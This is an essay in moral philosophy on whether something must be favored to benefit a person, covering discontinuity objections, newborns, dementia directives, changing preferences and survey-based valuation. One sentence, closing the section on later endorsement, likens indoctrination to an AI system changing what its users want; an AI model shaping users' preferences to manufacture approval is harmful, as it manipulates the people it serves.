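Other welfarists have the same problem in some form. If moral value depends only on welfare, and raising one person's welfare without changing anyone else's always makes an outcome better, then any jump in welfare is also a jump in moral value. Giving priority to the worse off can make the jump in moral value smaller. Suppose moral value is the sum of the square roots of people's welfare, and Judith has no other welfare. The pill then raises moral value by 10 instead of 100. But if the good were worth 10,000, the pill would raise moral value by 100, and the increase would keep growing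 without limit for better goods.

People who reject welfarism can avoid a jump in moral value. They might hold that fine playing makes the world better by 100 units whether or not it benefits the violinist, so nothing of moral importance is lost when she stops liking it. Extra-welfarists can take the same view of health. But adding the value of the playing to the violinist's own welfare doesn't remove the jump, because the total would be 200 for Iris and 100 for Judith, still a difference of 100.

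### Four repairs

The jump disappears if we change the formula. The table shows four ways to do this, with invented numbers. V is 0 when a is zero or negative, except under the last rule. The ramp rises steadily until a = 2 and is then flat. The floor gives everyone half of g whatever their attitude, plus half of what the ramp gives. Values can be compared only within a row, because the rules use different scales.

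| Rule | Indifferent (g = 100, a = 0) | Faintly favored (g = 100, a = 0.1) | Weakly favored (g = 100, a = 1) | Strongly favored (g = 100, a = 6) | Better thing, faintly favored (g = 1,000, a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure condition: V = g | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Multiplying: V = a × g | 0 | 10 | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| The smaller of a and g | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Ramp: V = g × a/2 up to a = 2, then g | 0 | 5 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
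| Floor: g/2, plus half the ramp | 50 | 52.5 | 75 | 100 | 525 |

On one theory, well-being is taking pleasure in the good. Delaney (2018), in *Taking Pleasure in the Good and Well-Being*, reports that the literature gives more attention to a version of this theory that multiplies pleasure and goodness than to one that adds them. Multiplying would also suit Kagan's view that three factors can affect the amount of well-being: the pleasure, the value of the good and how fully the person has it. If a student has mastered half of a subject worth 100 and takes only 0.1 units of pleasure in it, the product is 0.5 × 100 × 0.1, or 5.

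Well-being can depend on the amount of pleasure and still jump when pleasure rises above zero. Suppose the well-being someone gets from a thing is V = g × (1 + a) when a is above zero, and V = 0 otherwise, where g is the thing's worth and a is the amount of pleasure they take in it. More pleasure then always means more well-being, yet even the faintest pleasure in something worth 100 brings more than 100 units. To avoid the jump, the benefit has to approach zero as the pleasure does.

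Sarch formulates a desire theory on which the benefit does shrink in this way. A project's contribution to someone's welfare is their success in it, multiplied by its importance to them and by its worthiness. As the project comes to matter less to them, its contribution falls gradually to zero. Sarch thinks the theory is incomplete because of people like Bill, who wants nothing and has no projects, but has a birth defect that makes him enjoy walking across a room and the sound of a flushing toilet. The theory implies that these pleasures do him no good. So multiplying by importance can remove the jump in value, but critics of the condition view also object to its claim that things have no value for someone who doesn't want them.

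Multiplying doesn't fully answer Pummer's objection either. An attitude of 0.1 yields 10 units of welfare if the thing is worth 100, and 100,000 units if it is worth 1,000,000, so the difference between an attitude of 0.1 and indifference can still make an arbitrarily large difference to welfare. Multiplying does improve on the pure condition view, because the benefit of any particular good shrinks as the attitude gets fainter. The same is true of the ramp, but a ramp that reached its full height at a = 0.001 would be hard to tell from a jump.

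Taking the smaller of a and g does limit the difference, since someone whose attitude is 0.1 never gains more than 0.1. But limits of this kind lead to the opposite problem, which Pummer calls comparative insensitivity. In one of Pummer's examples, goods other than pleasure can add at most 1,000 to the well-being of a life, and their contribution rises toward this limit more and more slowly. Increasing these goods from 5 units to 200 adds 699 to well-being, while increasing them from 500 units to 20,000,000 adds less than 0.01. The rule in the table is even less sensitive. If someone favors two things at a = 1, both do that person the same amount of good, even if one is worth 1 and the other 1,000,000.

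A defender of the condition view can't avoid this difficulty by changing the numbers. If the value of a faintly favored thing rises without limit as the thing gets better, a slight attitude can make an enormous difference. If that value has a limit, and better things never do less good than worse ones, then beyond some point even enormous improvements in the thing make almost no difference to the person who has it.

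The "smaller of the two" rule also requires attitudes and worth to share a unit. With the earlier numbers, it gives the weakly favored friendship (g = 8, a = 1) a value of 1 and the strongly favored game (g = 2, a = 6) a value of 2. If we measure attitudes in units a tenth of the size, a becomes 10 for the friendship and 60 for the game. The friendship's value rises to 8 and the game's stays at 2, although nobody's feelings have changed. Delaney notes that the units don't match in the multiplicative formula either, but this does less harm because changing the unit of attitude multiplies all of a person's scores by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

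The floor removes the jump by giving up the condition, since playing now does Judith 50 units of good. Hooker, who rejects the view that the elements of well-being add to it only in combination, could accept this. On a multiplicative theory, pleasures taken in things with no objective value have no value themselves. Delaney suggests a similar device for these pleasures, adding 1 to the multiplier so that they still count for something. If we add 1 to the attitude instead, V = (a + 1) × g, and playing is worth 110 to someone who favors it at 0.1 and 100 to someone who is indifferent. There is no jump, but things can now benefit people who feel nothing for them, which Railton found intolerable.

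### A condition without a jump

Is there a better formula that keeps the condition, avoids the jump and still lets a faint liking bring a large benefit? A short proof rules this out. Take any good with a fixed g, and suppose that:

- V = 0 when a = 0 (the condition); and
- V is continuous at a = 0 (no jump).

Continuity at zero means that for any amount m above zero, there is some strength d above zero such that V differs from its value at a = 0 by less than m whenever a is between 0 and d. The preference condition makes V equal 0 at a = 0, so V itself is less than m in that range. However good the thing is, its benefit falls below any given positive amount when the liking for it is faint enough.

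For example, let g be 100 and m be 1. If we multiply, anyone whose attitude is below 0.01 gains less than 1 unit. On the ramp, the cutoff is 0.02.

The proof also implies that strength of attitude must affect the amount of benefit. If playing does a violinist 50 units of good at some strength of liking, there must be fainter likings at which it does her less than 25. A condition without a jump therefore acts as a measure near zero, but it doesn't have to elsewhere. On the ramp, liking the violin more makes no difference once a reaches 2. The Betterness Constraint can fail even near zero. On the ramp, something worth 1,000 that a person favors at 0.1 does them 50 units of good, while something worth 100 that they favor at 0.5 does them only 25.

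This result is awkward for anyone who infers from Railton's argument that any real attraction is enough for the full benefit, because that inference commits them to the jump. If they say instead that alienation comes in degrees, the strength of the liking helps determine the size of the benefit.

A further step is to leave g out altogether. On the resulting pure measure view, the difference between indifference and an attitude of 0.1 is always worth 0.1k, whatever the thing is. Pummer argues similarly for hedonism, since a hedonist can limit the well-being of painful lives without hypersensitivity. Pummer allows that a parallel argument might support the desire theory, but suspects it would be weaker. The floor avoids the jump too, so the discontinuity objection gives a reason to reject the pure condition view but doesn't settle whether to move toward the measure view or to let things benefit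 people who don't favor them.

### Whether some thresholds are real

Someone who wants to keep the jump could argue that well-being has real thresholds. Woodard describes a theory by Jennifer Hawkins that contains one. Hawkins ranks the lives a person might lead by how the person feels in them, then identifies a "limiting line for affect". Below this line, people feel so bad that it distorts their judgments, as when someone is so depressed that they believe everything in their life is worthless. Informed preferences take priority over feelings in ranking lives above the line, and the priority reverses below it.

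On this theory, a small change in feeling can make a large difference. Suppose we score feelings from 0 to 100 and the line is at 50. A woman would score 51 as a poet and 80 as an accountant, and her informed preference is to be a poet. Poetry is better for her, but if her score as a poet fell to 49, accountancy would be better.

Hawkins can explain why the line matters. A severely depressed person's evaluations are poor guides to what is good for that person, so it makes sense to rely on something else, although depression usually deepens gradually and the distortion presumably does too. The condition view needs a different explanation of what changes when the last trace of liking disappears, because Judith's judgment may be sound even though she doesn't care about playing.

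The best answer is probably that some liking differs in kind from none. Pummer describes a series of cases that makes this hard to believe. Someone takes pleasure in true beauty, and the pleasure is slightly less in each case than in the one before, until only awareness of the beauty is left. The last step is no bigger than the others, but on the pure condition view the person loses all of the value at that step and none before it. The answer is more convincing if the required attitude is a judgment, as it is for Dworkin, because judging something valuable seems different in kind from having no view about it. But confidence in such judgments also comes in degrees, and a defender would have to say how much is enough.

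Another reply is that words like "liking" are vague, so there is no exact point at which liking ends and value disappears. Pummer answers that this depends on what vagueness is. According to epistemicism, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, so value still jumps at some unknown point. Supervaluationists think that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Liking ends somewhere on each of these, so it's true that value jumps, although there may be no particular point at which it's true that it jumps. The reply therefore works only on a different theory of vagueness, and supervaluationism is arguably the standard one.

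The jump differs from lexical priority, on which no amount of one good can outweigh another. For example, someone might think that no number of pleasant drinks could make up for the loss of a friendship. They would compare lives by friendships first and count drinks only to break a tie. The condition view doesn't imply this. If a user weakly favors both, a friendship worth 8 does less good than five drinks worth 2 each. An unfavored friendship can't outweigh even one drink, but only because it is worth nothing to the user, whereas on a lexical view both goods have some value.

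Lexical views can also have jumps. Pummer notes that hedonists face a separate problem of hypersensitivity if they think that some amount of intense pleasure is better than any amount of mild pleasure. An extreme version counts only the intensity of pleasure, not its duration. It implies that a life of one second at an intensity of 1,000 is better than one of 10,000 years at 999.99999, which Pummer considers plainly false. The small difference in this case is between the pleasures being compared, whereas on the condition view it is in a person's attitude to the same thing.

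### Wholes, uncertainty and consent

Parfit's point that the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts explains how playing could be worth nothing to Judith and a lot to someone who loves it, but not why a faint liking should be enough. Holism doesn't require a jump, with or without joint necessity. The area of a rectangle isn't the sum of its height and width, and a rectangle with no width has no area, but a very narrow one still has very little area unless it is very tall. Holists don't have to accept joint necessity, and Woodard gives an example in which knowledge and virtue each have some value alone and enormous value together.

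We rarely know exactly how someone feels, and this uncertainty makes the jump less visible. Suppose Judith's agent can book her either a concert tour or a holiday. The tour will do her 100 units of good if she faintly likes playing and none if she doesn't, and the holiday will do her 30 either way. If the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she faintly likes playing, the tour has an expected value of 20, and the holiday is the better choice. The tour's expected value rises smoothly with the agent's confidence, by 1 unit for each percentage point.

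The actual value of the tour is still either 100 or 0. The jump also affects how much the agent should do to find out how Judith feels. Choosing after finding out has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30, or 44, so the information is worth 14, almost half as much as the holiday. If we instead multiply the tour's value by the strength of her preference, and her faint liking would be 0.1, the tour is worth at most 10, so the holiday is better either way and the information is worth nothing. The pure condition view therefore makes it important to detect a difference in feeling that may be almost too small to detect.

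Consent is a more promising model for a threshold. A patient who says "I suppose so" gives a surgeon permission to operate, and one who says nothing does not, though the two may feel almost the same about the operation. Greater enthusiasm would not give the surgeon more permission. But consent affects whether the surgeon may operate, not how much good the operation does. Removing a tumor would benefit both patients equally.

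Perhaps some of the appeal of the condition view comes from cases like Dworkin's unbeliever. If the lack of consent explains why forced churchgoing is wrong, we don't need a jump in value to explain it. Someone who thines the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare can't give this explanation. They can say only that a practice of waiting for consent tends to produce more welfare in the long run. Someone who thinks only that welfare determines how good outcomes are can give it, but they must accept that something besides welfare bears on what is right, such as a rule against treating people without their consent.

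### Attitudes below zero

If Judith came to hate playing, the pure condition formula would give playing a value of zero, the same as if she were indifferent to it, so the formula needs a separate rule for harm. Under the simplest rule, V = a whenever a is negative, a violinist would lose 100 units of value when her attitude fell from 0.1 to 0, but only 10 more if she then came to loathe the violin (a = −10).

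Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that we can't infer what is bad for people just from a theory of what is good for them. A condition that is plausible for benefits may be implausible for harms. L. W. Sumner, for example, holds that welfare consists in being happy while informed and autonomous. But suppose a mother is grieving because she falsely believes that her son has died. She is not informed, yet her grief is surely bad for her.

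Mathison also argues that hybrid theories give an implausible account of what is bad for people. Extending the multiplication rule below zero shows one way this can happen. The better a thing is, the worse the rule makes it for someone who slightly dislikes it. If Judith dislikes playing at −0.1, it is worth −10 to her, and if playing were ten times as good, the same dislike would make it worth −100. Worse, the rule can make a bad thing good for someone because they hate it. If being tortured has a g of −10 and the victim hates it at −5, the product is +50. So anyone who multiplies goodness by attitude needs a different rule for harms.

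Not every asymmetry between good and bad creates a jump. Mathison thinks pain is worse than equally intense pleasure is good. If, say, a unit of pain counts twice as much as a unit of pleasure, a graph of value against feeling is steeper below zero but still continuous.

In *Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025), Pallies questions whether a single scale can represent these attitudes. Pallies imagines three violinists, Newbie, Diva and Paycheck, playing at a party. Newbie expects the guests to ignore her but would be delighted to have their attention. Diva takes their attention for granted but would hate to be ignored. Paycheck doesn't care either way. All three are too absorbed in playing to find out whether anyone is listening. Pallies judges that attention is very good for Newbie but has little or no value for Diva, and that being ignored is very bad for Diva but not for Newbie. Neither matters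 much to Paycheck.

Newbie and Diva both prefer attention to being ignored, so this preference alone can't be what makes attention good for Newbie. On Pallies's view, something is good for a person because they are disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for them because they are disposed to take displeasure in it. A person can be strongly disposed to be upset by the lack of something but hardly disposed to enjoy having it.

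Anyone who holds a condition view therefore has to specify which attitude it requires. Suppose being heard is worth 100 units to anyone who meets the condition. If a preference for being heard is enough, Diva gains as much from it as Newbie does, which seems wrong. If the condition is pleasure in being heard, Diva gains nothing until she takes slight pleasure in it, and then gains all 100 units at once. The example also casts doubt on finding a preference condition's zero point by asking people whether they would rather have a thing than not, because Newbie and Diva would both say they would rather be heard.

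## Those who have expressed no preference, and those who change their minds

A hospital asks patients on its admission form whether they would like a quiet room. Ana leaves the question blank because she doesn't care. Ben leaves it blank because he hates to make a fuss, though noise keeps him awake and he badly wants to sleep. Nobody asks the three-day-old girl on the maternity ward. If a quiet room could benefit only people who said they wanted one, it would benefit none of the three.

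Defenders of the condition view mean the attitudes people hold, whether or not they express them, so Ben's silence is not a problem for the view. In the earlier formulas, Ana's attitude, *a*, is zero, while Ben's is well above zero but doesn't appear on the form. The baby may have no *a* at all if she can't form the attitude that a theory requires.

| View | Ana, who is indifferent | Ben, who wants the room but doesn't say so | The baby, if she can't form the attitude |
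|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Worth nothing to her | Worth g | Worth nothing to her |
| Measure | Worth nothing to her | Worth k × a, but the hospital doesn't know a | No answer, because there is no a to multiply |
| Evidence | Worth g, though her indifference suggests that g is low | Worth g, and the blank form reveals little about it | Worth g, which the hospital must estimate in other ways |

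A reservoir that a town builds now will supply people not yet born, who have no preferences today but will want clean water. The condition view and the measure view can both count this benefit, because both require only that people want the water when they receive it. A survey of current preferences would omit the benefit, except to the extent that respondents care about the people who come after them.

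Medical practice already distinguishes between patients who could once express a preference and those who never could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the orthodox legal view that people deciding for a formerly competent patient should work out what the patient would have chosen. For patients who have never been competent, they should decide by what is good for the patient, usually general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain. But a child or a person with a mild intellectual disability may be unable to weigh up two treatments and still love dancing, or one particular relative, and a good decision has to take those attachments into account. Only infants and people with much more severe impairments lack even attachments that could guide a decision, and the law still assumes that they have interests.

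### Not wanting to be healthy

Few people will object to the conclusion that a quiet room does Ana no good, but it is harder to accept that health does no good to someone who doesn't want it, except by helping them get other things. This is the missing-desires objection, and it applies to hybrid theories as well as desire theories. The philosopher David Brink argues that a simple, one-dimensional life is very bad for anyone with normal capacities, and that aspiring to one after full reflection makes it worse.

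Lauinger answers the objection in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*. On Lauinger's hybrid theory, a basic good such as health, friendship or accomplishment is part of a person's welfare only if they desire that good in general. They need not desire each instance, so someone who wants aesthetic experience can benefit from a song they have never heard of.

Lauinger argues that almost everyone has these general desires, though people rarely feel them. If a man takes the subway to a museum one week and flies to the mountains the next, the best explanation of both trips is that he wants to experience beauty. People who seem to lack such a desire usually have it too. An extreme introvert may want friends but dread being hurt. A depressed student who stays in bed may want to accomplish something, but want even more to avoid further pain, and believe that trying is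 futile. People with anorexia want to be both very thin and healthy, but they misperceive their bodies.

Lauinger accepts that there are rare exceptions. Many autistic people want friends, but some people with severe autism seem to have no desire for friendship. Lauinger thinks they are also unable to take part in friendship, and that a good cannot benefit someone who can't engage in it. If so, the hybrid theory correctly excludes friendship from their welfare.

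This last argument works only where the desire and the capacity are missing together. It doesn't extend to health, since a person can be healthy without taking part in anything. For health, Lauinger has to rely on the claim that everyone wants it, and on a rule that we may test theories only with cases that we have good evidence could occur. The rule excludes an imagined man who understands what health is and doesn't care about it. But the condition view still implies that health would be worth nothing to that man, and the implication is no more plausible because such people are rare.

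The reply also means that the condition rarely makes a difference, because if nearly everyone wants every basic good, the theory agrees with an objective list in nearly every case. The reply helps the measure view even less. The student's desire for accomplishment may be weak, and on that view an accomplishment is then worth little to the student, however much other people think it would improve the student's life. On the evidence view, the fact that nearly everyone pursues health is strong evidence that it is good for people, and one man's lack of interest is weak evidence that it isn't good for him.

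### Lin's argument from newborns

As Fanciullo noted, infants can be well or badly off even though they probably can't hold values. Lin's *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017) proposes testing theories of welfare, even those meant only for adults, by what they imply about newborns. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin calls a theory simple if it says a creature needs only something like pleasure or desire to be well off, and sophisticated if it requires more, such as beliefs about what is good. Lin counts Dorsey's and Sumner's theories as sophisticated.

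Defenders of a sophisticated theory can say that it applies only to those with the capacities it requires. Lin's argument is aimed at this reply:

1. A simple theory is true of a newborn called Baby. Suppose it is hedonism, and that Baby has a lot of pleasure and hardly any pain, so his welfare is high.
2. Baby grows up and becomes able to value things. The sophisticated theory now applies to him.
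3. For a while he doesn't use this ability, and his pleasures and pains stay the same.
4. On the sophisticated theory, nothing is good for him during this time, so his welfare has fallen to zero or below.
5. Merely gaining a capacity can't make someone so much worse off, so the sophisticated theory isn't true of adults either.

The change could be gradual, with the sophisticated theory counting for more as the capacity develops. That removes the sudden fall, but Baby still gets steadily worse off just by growing up.

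Dorsey accepts that welfare differs between infants and adults and tries to explain why. Kelley (2021) reports in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* that Dorsey thinks whatever is good for a creature must stand in a "kinship relation" to it, and that this relation can differ between kinds of creature. For those who can value things, their values create the relation. Davies (2020), in *In defence of welfare subjectivism*, proposes that welfare depends on people's judgments of what is good for them, or on their desires if they can't make such judgments. Davies thinks subjectivists need to use judgments for adults because of people who want their own lives to go badly. If such a person's life is going badly, their desire is satisfied, which seems to make their life go better. But on this theory, Baby's welfare could still fall at the moment when his desires stop counting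 and he has not yet made any judgments.

Kelley's own argument is about adults, so Dorsey's explanation doesn't apply to it. In it, Felicity, a philosophy professor, becomes convinced that nothing is good or bad for anyone, then has a happy marriage, close friends and a successful career. Mallory reaches the same conclusion, then spends the rest of her life in a secret prison, where her captors torture her every day. Both can make judgments about their own good, and both judge that nothing is good or bad for them. If welfare depends on such judgments, Felicity's life after her conversion is no better for her than Mallory's is for Mallory. Idealizing the judgments doesn't avoid this result if each woman would keep her opinion after considering everything.

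This is a powerful objection to Dorsey's theory but a weaker one to Dworkin's endorsement constraint. Felicity could judge that friendship is valuable while denying that it is good *for her*, and endorsing something in Dworkin's sense may require only the first judgment. But newborns can't make either judgment. Both arguments therefore favor versions of the condition view that require only enjoyment or attraction, such as Fanciullo's. The baby on the maternity ward can enjoy being warm and may be able to enjoy the quiet.

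### Frey on language and desire

A simple desire theory avoids Lin's argument only if newborns can have desires. R. G. Frey's *Interests and Rights* (1980) denies that any creature without language can have them, as part of an argument that animals have no interests of the kind that could give them rights. In Frey's example, a person who wants a Gutenberg Bible for a collection must believe that the collection lacks one, which means believing that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. A creature without language can't believe that a sentence is true, so it has no beliefs and therefore no desires.

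The weakest step is from believing something to believing that a sentence is true. If every belief were about a sentence, then believing that the sentence "The bowl is empty" is true would require a belief about a further sentence, and so on without end. MDWiki's *Raymond Frey* reports two other objections: an animal or infant might have a belief without having the concept of belief, and human beings could hardly have developed language if they had no beliefs before they could speak.

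Wanting a rare book may well require language, but that doesn't show that wanting food does. Frey considered whether a dog could have simple desires that involve no beliefs, and objected that it would have to be aware of having them, which would require self-consciousness. But a person can want to sleep without reflecting that they want it, and there seems to be no reason why a dog couldn't want food in the same way.

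*R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008) reproduces a passage in which Frey writes that animals can suffer, and so must be conscious, but lack the awareness needed to see their experiences as their own. So even if Frey were right about desire, a dog with a broken leg would still be in pain, but on a theory that counts only desires, the pain would not be bad for the dog. That is a reason to reject either the theory or Frey's account of desire, not to think that the dog has nothing at stake.

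### When earlier and later wishes conflict

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes a struggling artist named Paul, who cares about what he values as well as how he lives. On a scale from 0 to 1, he scores his present life at 0.8 and life as a successful banker, with a banker's values, at 0.3. But if he became that banker, he would score the banker's life at 1. The change would leave him 0.5 worse off by his present preferences, but 0.2 better off if we score each life by the preferences he would have while living it.

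Voorhoeve thinks neither method is satisfactory. Using only the later preferences ignores Paul's interest in deciding what sort of person he becomes, and using only the present ones ignores what he will think of his own life. This is a serious problem for the measure view. The pure condition view avoids it, because Paul favors each life while living it, and which is better for him depends on g. On the evidence view, we should ask which Paul is the better judge. The banker has the advantage of having tried both lives, but may have forgotten what he saw in art.

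Unlike Paul, people with advanced dementia often can't reconsider their old values. Suppose a woman who prizes her intellect signs a directive refusing any treatment that would prolong her life if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia and an infection that antibiotics would cure. She no longer cares about her intellect, and she enjoys gardening and music.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, observes that we can consider a person with dementia as she is now or in the light of her whole life. He treats her present interests and those of her whole life as belonging to the same person, so anyone acting for her faces a conflict between them. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he gives priority to her earlier wishes. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values come about. Critical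 interests don't depend on experience. If a sailor loved his wooden boat, for example, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after his death. Dworkin thinks the critical interests of a person with dementia remain her most important ones, because she has lost the ability to form new ones.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes this last claim. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values. Patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease often lose the second ability but keep the first. Someone too confused to arrange a visit may still think that family matters and take pride in helping others. If the woman still values things, her present values should guide her care, and other people can help her act on them. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser goes further and denies that former values affect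 the interests of patients who can no longer care about them.

Jaworska is right that Dworkin dismisses present values too quickly, but her view has odd results. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, gives the example of Ms. Bell, who always wanted to keep certain heirlooms in the family. At 85, she has dementia and happily gives them to neighbors. Jaworska later lowered her threshold to the capacity to care about anything. On that version, at 85, Ms. Bell has no interest in keeping the heirlooms in the family, because she still cares about making people happy. If she cares about nothing by 88, her old wish counts again. It is hard to see why the wish's relevance should depend on whether she cares about other things.

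Franklin-Hall proposes considering each value separately. A former value still counts if the person can no longer understand why they held it, because they never really revised it. In the philosopher Dennis McKerlie's words, "the disease changed her mind." A contented husband's former wish to stay a bachelor no longer counts, because he can remember what appealed to him about being single and explain why he gave it up. Ms. Bell's present pleasure in giving also counts. Where old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining that the person as she was before the illness is watching her present life with sympathy and knows that she is about to take her present self's place.

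This proposal conflicts with one natural version of the condition view. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, argues that something can benefit a person at a time only if they respond to it positively then, or would if they knew about it. Franklin-Hall objects with the case of Jay, who abandoned his family and longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She forgives him in a voicemail, but he is so ill when he hears it that it only annoys him, and he dies before he recovers. Hawkins's view implies that her forgiveness did not benefit him, but Franklin-Hall thinks it did, because Jay's annoyance did not reflect what he really cared about. However, a passing illness only hid Jay's attitude, whereas Ms. Bell's is gone for good, so someone could agree with Franklin-Hall about Jay and still side with Hawkins about the heirlooms.

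The stakes are much higher for the woman with the infection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Jaworska argues that the patient's present interest in survival can outweigh even a serious earlier wish to die, because a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. On the measure view, the answer depends on whether the strength of the old wish still counts, which the view leaves open. On the evidence view, the directive is poor evidence of what living with dementia is like, because she wrote it before she knew, and her pleasure in the garden is better evidence. But if intellectual dignity is an objective good, she was a better judge of it when she signed the directive.

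### Endorsement that comes later

Suppose a boy's parents make him practice the piano. He hates it and thinks it pointless, but at 30 he is glad they did. Wilkinson argues in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* that no interpretation of the constraint gives sensible results when people change their minds about the value of their lives. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Endorsement at the time.** The practice did the boy no good, and his later gratitude can't change that.
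- **The latest verdict.** The practice was good for him. But if he decides at 80 that music is worthless, then a lifetime of playing that he loved did him no good either. Wilkinson cites Parfit's example of poets whose judgment of their own work gets worse with age.
- **Endorsement at any time.** Both the practice and the playing were good for him. But officials can now force an unbeliever to go to church in the hope that he will come to value it, so Dworkin can no longer say that such paternalism defeats itself.

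A later attitude may make an earlier event good for someone without changing the past. Franklin-Hall suggests that a person becomes better off once both the attitude and the thing it favors have occurred. The pianist would then benefit at 30 from what he did at ten. This makes sense of his gratitude, but his parents could not have known that he would be grateful.

It also matters how the endorsement came about. Dworkin did not count endorsement that results from brainwashing. Wilkinson mentions a less restrictive test, under which endorsement counts if it responds to reasons. George Sher uses this test to defend policies that people come to endorse only later, and Sumner agrees that endorsement can be genuine even if it began in indoctrination. The pianist passes if he would change his mind after hearing a good argument against his years of practice. A churchgoer who believes only out of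 fear probably fails. But one who was forced to attend and now believes for considered reasons passes, so the test permits much of the paternalism that Dworkin wanted to rule out.

The measure view has more trouble with people who change their minds, because if only the strength of a preference matters, the most effective indoctrination does the most good. The evidence view handles these cases more simply. If a program leaves 90 percent of people grateful whether or not it helped them, their gratitude is no evidence that it helped. The same reasoning applies when an AI system changes what its users want.

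### What a person would want

Railton's version of the condition also counts what would appeal to a better-informed version of the person, so it might cover everyone who has expressed no preference. How well it does so depends on how much the imagined person differs from the real one. To know what Ben would tell a nurse who asked him, we need only imagine the conversation, and his answer would report a desire he already has. A better-informed Ben, who knows how much sleep would speed his recovery, still starts from the real Ben's concerns.

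Even information can change a person a great deal. Lauinger imagines a trusting man who becomes fully informed and so learns that his wife has been having an affair with his best friend. The informed man may become guarded and want things that the actual man would hate. Something could then satisfy the condition and still be alien to the person it is supposed to benefit.

To idealize the baby's preferences, we would have to add language, judgment and a conception of her own future, and the result would be an adult. We can guess that this adult would want the baby to be healthy, but mainly because we already think health is good for babies. Brink's objection to idealized desires explains the difficulty. If the idealization adds only information and clear thinking, it is a matter of luck whether the imagined adult wants the baby to be healthy. If it also guarantees that she wants what is worth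 wanting, it relies on objective value, as critics of informed preferences suspected.

Hypothetical preferences therefore help the condition view much more with people like Ben than with newborns. A defender can account for newborns better by requiring only enjoyment, which they can feel. Neither solution requires anyone to express a preference.

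## What surveys show about the size of stated preferences

On the measure view, we learn how much good something does a person by learning how strongly they favor it. Economists have tried for decades to measure that strength by asking people. In a contingent valuation survey, they describe something that has no market price, such as a protected coast, and ask people what they would pay for it.

Researchers have used these surveys to study health, transportation and many other issues. Governments also use them to estimate passive-use value, the value people place on a coast or a species that they may never see. Market prices show what an oil spill costs fishermen and hotel owners, but they don't reflect the loss to people who only care that the coast exists. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, reports on a survey he helped run for the state of Alaska after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled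 oil off its coast in 1989. The survey put Americans' willingness to pay to avoid a similar spill at about $3 billion. Another estimate put the direct loss from missed recreation at $4 million.

### From a scenario to $17.2 billion

In 2010, BP's Deepwater Horizon accident released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets* (Bishop, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) describes the survey that followed. Interviewers visited a random sample of American households and questioned 3,656 people. They explained what the Gulf was like before the accident, what the oil had harmed and how long recovery would take. They then described a program that would prevent the same harm from another spill in the next 15 years, for a one-time tax on each household.

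Each respondent voted for or against the program at one of five tax amounts, chosen at random. The researchers also varied which harms they described. Some respondents heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| Share voting for the program | $15 | $65 | $135 | $265 | $435 |
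|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set of injuries | 52.2% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Larger set of injuries | 57.7% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 28.1% |

A vote shows only whether the most a household would pay is above or below the tax. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, set out a standard formula for turning such votes into a lower bound on the average:

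lower bound = sum over all taxes of: tax × (share voting yes at that tax − share voting yes at the next higher tax)

With the larger set of injuries, support falls from 57.7 percent at $15 to 48.8 percent at $65. The formula therefore treats 8.9 percent of households as willing to pay $15 and no more. The full sum is:

15 × 0.089 + 65 × 0.108 + 135 × 0.034 + 265 × 0.065 + 435 × 0.281 = $152

The published figure is $153. Multiplied by the 112,647,215 households that the sample represents, it comes to $17.2 billion.

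About $122 of the $152 comes from the 28.1 percent who voted yes at the highest tax. If the researchers had set the highest tax at $265, the same votes would have given a lower bound of about $105. A lower bound is meant to be cautious, so $153 isn't wrong, but it depends heavily on the highest tax the researchers chose. BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. Because the details of the settlement are confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the survey affected it.

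### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

After the Exxon Valdez spill, Exxon paid for experiments on whether surveys of what people would pay to protect nature are accurate. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked separate groups of shoppers what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group was told the program would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answer was essentially the same in all three groups, so the group asked about 200,000 birds said it would pay about a hundredth as much per bird as the group asked about 2,000. This surprised Desvousges, who had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

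Economists call this insensitivity to scope. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and the atmosphere, appointed a panel to judge the survey method. The amount people would pay need not rise in proportion to the number of birds, because the first 2,000 may matter more to them than the next 2,000. But in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) found it hard to see how consistent preferences could put a substantial value on the first 2,000 birds and none on the next 198,000. Critics suggest that people are paying for a "warm glow", the feeling of having done something good, which may be much the same however many birds they save.

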